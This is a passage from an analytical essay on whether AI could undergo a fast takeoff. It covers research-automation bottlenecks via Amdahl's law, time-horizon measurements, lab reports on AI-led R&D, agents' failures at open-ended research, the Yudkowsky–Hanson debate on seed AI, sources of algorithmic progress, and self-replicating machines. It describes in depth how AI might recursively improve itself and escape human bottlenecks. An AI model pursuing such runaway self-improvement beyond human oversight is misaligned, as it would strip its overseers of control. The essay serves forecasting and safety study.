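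Erdil and colleagues had a similar problem with the American economy. Research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 66 years of data helped to distinguish λ from β only about as much as three years would have if the two had moved independently.

Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss results from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs but 2.5-fold for the largest. Some discoveries may therefore be valuable only to those who keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals computing power times the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold changes nothing, but increasing computing power tenfold as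 well raises capability to a million.

They also give a good reason to doubt that this would stop a takeoff. Companies whose computing power was growing rapidly had strong reasons to look for methods that suit large computers and little reason to look for others. An AI working on fixed hardware would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the richest research groups have hardly needed them.

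Progress might also come in spurts. If two steps each use half the computing in a training run, an AI that eliminates the computing needed for one of them only doubles the efficiency of the run. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast by using the chip better. AI may find many improvements of this sort, because a computer can check them quickly, and then slow down when only the harder parts remain.

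Even a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself could contribute to a takeoff. A company with better AI earns more money and can buy more chips, an effect that the test on fixed hardware does not measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger economic loops to be slower.

AI companies could settle some of these questions because they know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Outsiders have to rely on estimates. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used one third as much computing as training. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, a ratio 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. Their estimates of σ would not change if their ratio was wrong by a constant factor, but they could change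 if the true ratio varied over time.

The best evidence would come from randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive for companies, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which AI replaces some of the human labour. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or twice as much of both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but these managers already divide real budgets between staff and computing.

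Better measurements of σ and r would not test the assumption that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software: it makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In its model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so cheap AI labour can't fully make up for a task that still needs a person. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

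## How much of AI research has to be automated?

AI research is automated when AI systems do the work of making new AI systems. How much of that work they must do before progress can run away depends on which tasks are left to people and how long those tasks take. Even very cheap AI researchers can't speed up a project much if it keeps stopping to wait for a person. In this section, takeoff means a rise in capability.

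### The tasks and the limit they set

Economists usually study automation by dividing a job into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) does this for companies that build leading AI models. It lists more than sixty tasks in six groups:

- deciding what to work on, and what to continue or stop
- designing experiments and planning the engineering
- building code and datasets
- running training and tests, and keeping the computers working
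- analysing the results
- communicating findings and decisions.

An AI that only wrote code would leave the rest of AI research at its old speed. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw easy examples first. Besides writing the code, she has to decide whether the idea deserves a week of work, choose a comparison that could prove her wrong, and keep the training run going. Then she has to work out whether a small gain is real and persuade her colleagues to use the method in the next large model.

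Engineers calculate the effect of speeding up part of a process with a formula called Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 90 days' worth of a 100-day project 30 times faster, that part takes three days. The other ten days are unchanged, so the project takes 13 days and is 7.7 times faster. If AI does 99 days' worth, also 30 times faster, the project takes 4.3 days and is 23 times faster.

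| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 30 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 23 | 100 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 30 | Unlimited |

With 90 per cent of the work automated, the project can never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. This limit has the same effect on a software feedback loop as a shortage of computing power. The next table uses the favourable case from the last section, where λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and software efficiency normally doubles in eight months. It assumes that the automated work takes no time and that people's share of the work stays fixed.

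| Share left to people | Greatest increase in research effort | Time for the first doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 times | 2 months | 12½ years |
| 2 per cent | 50 times | 3 weeks | 5 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 times | 4 days | 9½ months |

If people still do a tenth of the work, efficiency rises eightfold in about nine months, and then progress slows because improvements keep getting harder to find. A thousandfold gain within a year requires the human share to fall almost to zero, but it can start higher. AI that speeds up research also leads sooner to AI that can do the remaining tasks, so, as Epoch AI notes, an intelligence explosion could begin well before AI research is fully automated.

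### How reorganising the work changes the limit

Automating 90% of a company's research work can speed it up at most tenfold, and the company has to reorganise to get close to that limit. Suppose 90 employees write code and ten choose the experiments. If AI takes over the coding but the ten are already busy, the company can't choose experiments any faster. It gets close to a tenfold gain only if the 90 programmers can learn to choose experiments well.

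To speed up research more than tenfold, the company has to reduce the human work each result requires. Suppose that in the earlier project, people spent six of the ten human days checking code and four choosing what to try. If people check only a tenth of the code and AI checks the rest at 30 times human speed, the project takes 7.8 days instead of 13, which makes it 13 times faster than the original. However, this increases the risk that a serious error gets through.

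Computing power can also replace some judgement. A researcher who would have spent a day picking the best of ten ideas can have AI test all ten. This helps when each experiment needs little computing power, but does little for a method that someone has to test on the largest models. Other tasks may disappear, such as Epoch AI's example of writing a memo to summarise a project's main findings, which AI systems might not need if they have better ways to share information. Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems might do research so differently that a list of tasks based on human work would miss what matters.

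Automation can also create work for humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Staff also had far more ideas for new projects than the company could pursue. It is hard to predict from a list of tasks whether a company can reorganise fast enough to keep up with problems like these.

### How long a task AI can finish alone

METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. The horizon has recently been doubling about every four months.

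Success half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50 per cent horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon as 27 minutes. Even an 80 per cent chance of success at each step is poor for a long project, because a project with ten steps that must all succeed would succeed about one time in nine.

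METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was close to the most it could measure without new tasks. METR therefore can't use these tests to determine whether a stronger model could work alone for two days or two weeks. Epoch AI objects that the tests leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. So the horizons are good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined tasks, but they aren't enough to estimate p for a whole laboratory.

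### How much faster people work

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they took 19 per cent longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with later tools, many programmers didn't want to do tasks without AI, so the results were hard to interpret.

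The trial tested the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so it no longer shows whether AI speeds programmers up. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported when the company polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. Anthropic itself believed the true gain was somewhat lower, and cited METR's research as one reason.

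In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, objecting to its sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. All the figures in the table are self-reported, and Claude itself made the judgements behind the last three rows.

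| What Anthropic measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code in its products and systems written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80 per cent, May 2026 |
| How much faster a small training program ran after Claude rewrote it | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26 per cent, November 2025 | 76 per cent, May 2026 |
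| How often Claude suggested a better next step than a researcher who had gone off course | 51 per cent, November 2025 | 64 per cent, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 per cent, February 2026 | 26 per cent, August 2026 |

The share of code written by AI is easy to count, but writing code is only part of AI research. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

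The training-program test covers the whole cycle of rewriting code, running it and timing it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast, so Claude is now clearly better than people at this task. But the figure of 52 measures the program's speedup rather than how much faster Claude worked, so it can't serve as k in the formula. Anthropic warned that the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautioned against expecting similar gains in real training.

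The fourth row comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had followed an unhelpful direction. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. Because these moments were chosen for the researchers' mistakes, their choices were easy to improve on. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, Claude's suggestion was judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise over five months shows that newer models choose better, but the second set suggests that they were still well behind researchers who were choosing well.

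The last row comes from the R&D Automation Index, part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was.

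The ratings follow Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and a person puts the parts together. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it. At level 5, people have little or nothing to do. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached level 3 or above, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI assess AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

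We can't put these percentages straight into the formula, because a task's level doesn't measure how much human time it still takes. If Claude led every task, and supervising it took a tenth of the time the work used to take, research could still go at most ten times faster. The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is also less abrupt than it looks, because a task that was almost at level 4 in February counted for nothing, and a small improvement could make it count in full.

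In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's own figures, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work.

The system still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate these rates and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the rates may not represent the hardest or vaguest work. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text its agents produced, though this is weak evidence about their ability to plan,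 since an important decision may take only a sentence. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown considerably, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI doubted that overall progress would keep up with the number of experiments, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

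### Whether the whole company moves faster

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent about 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining its internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration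 to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been lower than METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The post also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

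Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were right about some tasks, the company as a whole could gain far less. If half the work goes 12 times faster and the rest doesn't change, the formula gives a total speed-up of about 1.8 times.

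There are good reasons to be cautious about the twofold figure. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI systems learn most readily. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. Other researchers can't fully check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

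Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could speed up further.

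METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. A doubled pace is a large effect for a technology that may have slowed programmers down in early 2025, but it is still far from what a fast takeoff would need. At twice the usual speed, software efficiency would double every four months, and ten doublings would take more than three years even if improvements got no harder to find.

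### Where agents fail at research

Most of these measurements concern tasks with a clear measure of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without one. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

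For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate funds for experiments. It could use the Internet, rent computers and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's two papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering much better than expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

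The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. They tested the hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too quickly and settled for weaker claims. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

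Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all its money in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, and the study acknowledges that some of its core team doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The low grades are still hard to dismiss, because the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers. But the result may date quickly. Anthropic had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of its stronger model, Fable 5, so the team couldn't test it properly, and companies have released better models since.

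Anthropic had reported a success when it gave a group of Claude agents a question that sounds just as open, how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure whether a change had helped. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Together the two studies suggest that agents can invent and test ideas when a score guides them, but do much worse when they have to judge their own progress.

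From the failures, Kirgis and colleagues identified five weaknesses:

- judging how good the evidence has to be before an answer is worth publishing
- finding a new way forward when the research design turns out to be flawed
- giving up a failing approach and starting again
- planning the use of time, money and computing power
- following instructions throughout a project lasting several days.

The last two may be problems of memory and training that developers can fix fairly soon. The first three involve deciding what to do after something goes wrong, and they may have a common cause. The study's co-authors could not agree on whether that cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion. Anthropic has an interest in showing progress, while the group behind the study is sceptical of a runaway, yet both describe nearly the same gap. Anthropic thinks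 people are still better at picking worthwhile problems, knowing which findings to believe and recognising when to abandon an approach.

That list is short, but an item on it could involve a lot of work. Good judgement about training methods may be of little use for designing datasets, in which case "judgement" covers many separate skills. Kirgis and colleagues also tried a form of self-improvement, having Fable 5 improve the software that guided the agents. Fable 5 repeated some of the agents' mistakes. It gave too much weight to a single trial and changed rules throughout without fixing the basic problems.

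Anthropic argues that these weaknesses may not hold AI research back much, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. Research effort could rise at most 11-fold if people kept 9 per cent of the work, and at most 100-fold if they kept 1 per cent. Even with a 100-fold rise, ten doublings of efficiency would take about three years in the favourable case. So even if Anthropic's figure is right, a fast takeoff on fixed hardware would still require AI to take over most of the direction-setting.

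## Are the missing abilities few and separable?

AI agents can already do much of the engineering in AI research, but people still choose the problems and notice when a project has gone wrong. If that judgement is one compact skill, a single discovery might supply it and suddenly remove the last human bottleneck, but if it is many unrelated skills, developers will probably have to add them one at a time. It helps to know whether past progress in AI came from a few large insights or many small ones, and whether a machine can do research without most other human abilities. In this section, takeoff means a rise in capability.

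### A few big wins or many small insights

In September 1998 Yudkowsky described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five wins: HEARSAY II (a program for understanding speech), David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, Copycat (a program that made analogies) and EURISKO. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That is far from true, so Hanson concluded that progress depends on many little insights, which take years of reading and experience to gather.

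Yudkowsky wrote the page the same day, with one sentence for each win. His sentence for neural networks described capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He pointed out that general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand, because it is a complex insight into the large structure of science.

This answers Hanson's test but somewhat weakens the case for a seed AI. If nobody can use a big insight without the surrounding knowledge, a seed AI needs that knowledge too. Of the items on the list, only neural networks are central to today's leading systems, so even someone who believes in big wins may not be able to identify them.

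John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson answered that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise so much. Later that month he made the same objection to big wins. Yudkowsky had said that an intelligent compiler could shrink his planned AI to a tenth of its size, and Hanson replied that an argument about speed has to include how long things take.

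Hanson then suggested a simple model, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. The AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. A better AI tries ideas faster, but it uses up the easiest ones first.

Seventy-three successive improvements of 10 per cent would make the AI about 1,000 times better. Suppose the first takes a month. If later ones are no harder and each speeds up the work by 10 per cent, all 73 take 11 months. If each also needs 10 per cent more work than the last, every improvement takes a month and the same gain takes six years. Many small insights can therefore produce a fast takeoff if they don't get harder to find too quickly.

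The number of insights needed matters more for who gets ahead. One lucky team can find a big insight and keep it secret, but if progress takes a thousand small ones, whoever has the most researchers, human or automated, has the advantage.

### Architecture and content

By 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about whether AI improves mainly through better architecture or by accumulating content. Hanson had adopted Lenat's view that people should enter knowledge by hand until AI could read and learn for itself. He expected AI to be able to use Cyc's orderly entries well before it could use ordinary human writing. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* noted that by 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

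Language models reversed the order Hanson expected, because they learned from ordinary web pages without Cyc. He was right that AI needed an enormous amount of content, but wrong about how it would get it. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which he had called a failure in 1998.

Readers of the essay also disagreed about what had made GPT-4 better than GPT-3. One cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had credited a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. Another attributed most of the difference to more computing power. He thought the first system to reach a new level often contains a lot that later versions don't need, and he was willing to bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas.

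In 1998 Yudkowsky warned that without a specific AI design to discuss, the two sides could only trade analogies. Researchers now have specific designs and can take them apart to see which pieces matter.

### Where the efficiency of language models came from

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the changes responsible. They ran experiments called ablations on a small modern model, replacing one improved component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

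Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older design to the transformer, gave a 21.7-fold gain. But when they combined the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9-fold, so improvements can evidently help much less together than their separate gains suggest.

To explain the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some changes are worth more in larger training runs. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which can compare the words in a passage directly, needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest standard of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating this trend to a typical notable model of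 2023 gives a 352-fold gain.

The other change that helped more at larger scales is Chinchilla scaling, named after a DeepMind model. Developers following an earlier rule had used too much of their computing power to make models larger and too little to train them on more text.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
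| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the total, counted in doublings. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's big wins, but it depends on extrapolating a trend over roughly five orders of magnitude, from the LSTMs in the experiment, which used less than 10¹⁷ operations, to the typical notable model of 2023, which used about 10²². Ho raises this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers have also spent years learning to train transformers well, and similar effort might have improved LSTMs. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

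They also ran no experiments on training data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han did, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. The 2025 data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

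These results are more consistent than they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues started with the technology of 2012, so their period includes the invention of the transformer. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Since the transformer, much of the measurable progress at small scale has come from collecting and sorting text. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, researchers started with scrapes of the whole web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

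Here too the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44, but the newest data and recipe together gave only about a 15-fold gain. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

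Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the gains that more computing doesn't explain. Ho thinks data and scale both matter. He notes that the algorithms behind GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look very different. Yet at his best guess of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2.

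Hanson based his view on innovation in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few larger ones, and that citations show no field advancing mainly in large jumps. The experiments on language models are more direct evidence than citations, and they suggest that one larger advance can outweigh dozens of small ones. But people then needed years of small improvements, and far more text and computing, to get most of the benefit from that advance.

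### Why gains that need scale count against a small seed

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, all algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. They estimate that hardware improved 32-fold over ten years. A seed AI limited to such small training runs would gain little even from a discovery as important as the transformer.

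It might not recognise the discovery either. An idea that becomes very valuable at large scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test. Ho suggests that training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, although it became very important for larger models.

This objection is much more serious for a mind on a single graphics card than for one with a roomful of equipment. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish the run of 10¹⁶ operations in under two minutes. It would need about four years to train the typical notable model of 2023, but a thousand such cards working at full speed would need only a day and a half. The leading models use far more computing than either of these runs.

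The evidence also comes entirely from neural networks people have already invented. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm, and an automated researcher might find methods that work well at small scale. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them by now. He now thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he used to, but still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year.

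Progress can be fast even if it requires many small improvements, as long as AI can test them quickly. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that much of the past progress in training data looks like work an automated researcher could do by training models on different selections of text and keeping the one that gives the best results. Such progress could speed up a great deal without another big insight.

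### Language models as partial copies of human writing

A language model starts with random internal numbers. During pretraining, a program shows it part of a text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. Learning some of the mathematics or programming that an author knew helps the model predict the next line of that author's proof or computer program.

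A model trained on human writing differs from both a compact seed AI and an emulation. Its code can be short, but most of its abilities come from text written by millions of people. Because it learned from their writing rather than from the workings of their brains, it combines abilities from different people, has no one person's memories, and lacks whatever they never wrote down.

The 2019 text collection in Patel and Han's experiment has about 9 billion tokens, which would take someone about 150 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Newer models learn from far more. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. He thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data instead.

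Once a large model exists, however, developers can pack much of its ability into a smaller one by distillation, which means training the small model to imitate the large one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training computing. The 3 per cent doesn't include the computing used to train the original. Likewise, people can run a modest language model on a laptop, although developers needed data centres to train it.

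A small seed might therefore come at the end of a large project. Its builders would need humanity's writing and a data centre to make it, but the finished program might need neither to start improving itself. How far it could get on a small machine would depend on how many of the later improvements required large amounts of data or computing power.

### Uneven abilities and transfer

Nobody has yet shown that an AI can become a good researcher by learning only the skills that researchers use. Companies have so far started with a broad model and trained it further on programming, mathematics and other tasks. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes two theories of the brain that bear on whether a narrower approach could work. If the brain is a collection of specialised mechanisms, research may depend on many of them. If it mainly uses one general learning method, a machine with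 such a method could learn research without first learning everything else people do.

Language models are evidence for general learning, since one training method has given them many abilities. But those abilities are uneven. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents they tested were much better at engineering than at judging their own progress. A human researcher with the same engineering skill would usually have learned better judgement while acquiring it.

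Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cites how companies train models as evidence that skills transfer poorly. A supply chain of firms builds environments where AI models practise using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if companies were close to an AI that learned like a person, there would be little point in teaching it these skills in advance. This is a reasonable inference about how models learn, but companies may also teach the skills in advance because it is the quickest way to sell a useful product.

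Patel and Han's experiment contains a small example of weak transfer. One of their collections, the Pile, mixed web pages with scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it did much worse on the easy English questions than models trained on the older, simpler 2019 collection. Patel and Han think that little of what the models learned from specialised text may have carried over. But the models were tiny, part of the result is an extrapolation, and the two researchers expect the Pile to do better in larger models.

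Reasoning models provide some evidence in the other direction. Developers trained the early ones largely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. According to Ho, they improved on both mathematics problems and difficult science questions about as much as they would have with ten times more computing power in training. This suggests that some of the skill transferred to science. But the science questions also have definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about abilities such as choosing a research topic or abandoning a bad one.

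Research judgement may be hard to train mainly because it is hard to grade. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 for running the model. At that rate, 10,000 attempts at a paper would cost $30 million, not counting the experiments, and a large company could run them at the same time. Someone would still have to decide which papers were good, and the agents' own reviewers can help only if their standards are reliable. If AI learned to grade research well, agents could very quickly get plenty of practice in research judgement.

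Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a broader objection, that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. The objection is even weaker for a takeoff that begins in AI research, because an AI company first needs examples from only one profession, and its own staff produce them every day.

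### How much of a person, and how much of humanity

Yudkowsky was right that AI research needs few of the abilities people use for movement and daily life. Agents can write code, run experiments and produce papers without being able to walk, cook or raise children. He was also right that one change of architecture could help more than dozens of smaller changes. But these agents began with a large share of what people have written, rather than growing from a few programming skills, and the most important change of architecture helped those with large computers far more than others.

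The same evidence weakens the case for copying a whole mind, because machines now do much of a researcher's work without being copies of anyone. An emulation of an experienced scientist would still have an advantage, because it would include that person's judgement, and judgement is where current agents are weakest.

The way language models came about supports Hanson's view the most, but it doesn't mean that a takeoff needs the whole economy. A single company can store humanity's writing on its own computers and reuse it for every new model. It does have to keep getting new hardware, because chips wear out and a growing AI needs more chips and electricity.

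## How small can a self-sustaining set of machines be?

In this section, takeoff means a rise in physical output. To increase that output quickly, an AI that had advanced rapidly in a data centre would need machines that build more machines. If a roomful of equipment could copy itself from raw materials, a single project could build its own industry. But if copying requires most of the world's supply chains, output can grow only as fast as they do.

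### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study whether a machine could copy itself. Sceptics argued that such a machine would need a complete description of itself. Since the description would be part of the machine, the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

Von Neumann found a way around this. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe his simplest design, a machine with an arm that moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It works as follows:

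1. The machine reads on a memory tape which part it needs next.
2. It picks up a part, checks it, and throws it back if it is the wrong one.
3. It joins the right part to the ones it has already assembled.
4. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches it on.

Von Neumann's self-copying machine builds a new machine by following instructions on a tape, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. Von Neumann also proved that self-copying is possible in a more abstract model, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states.

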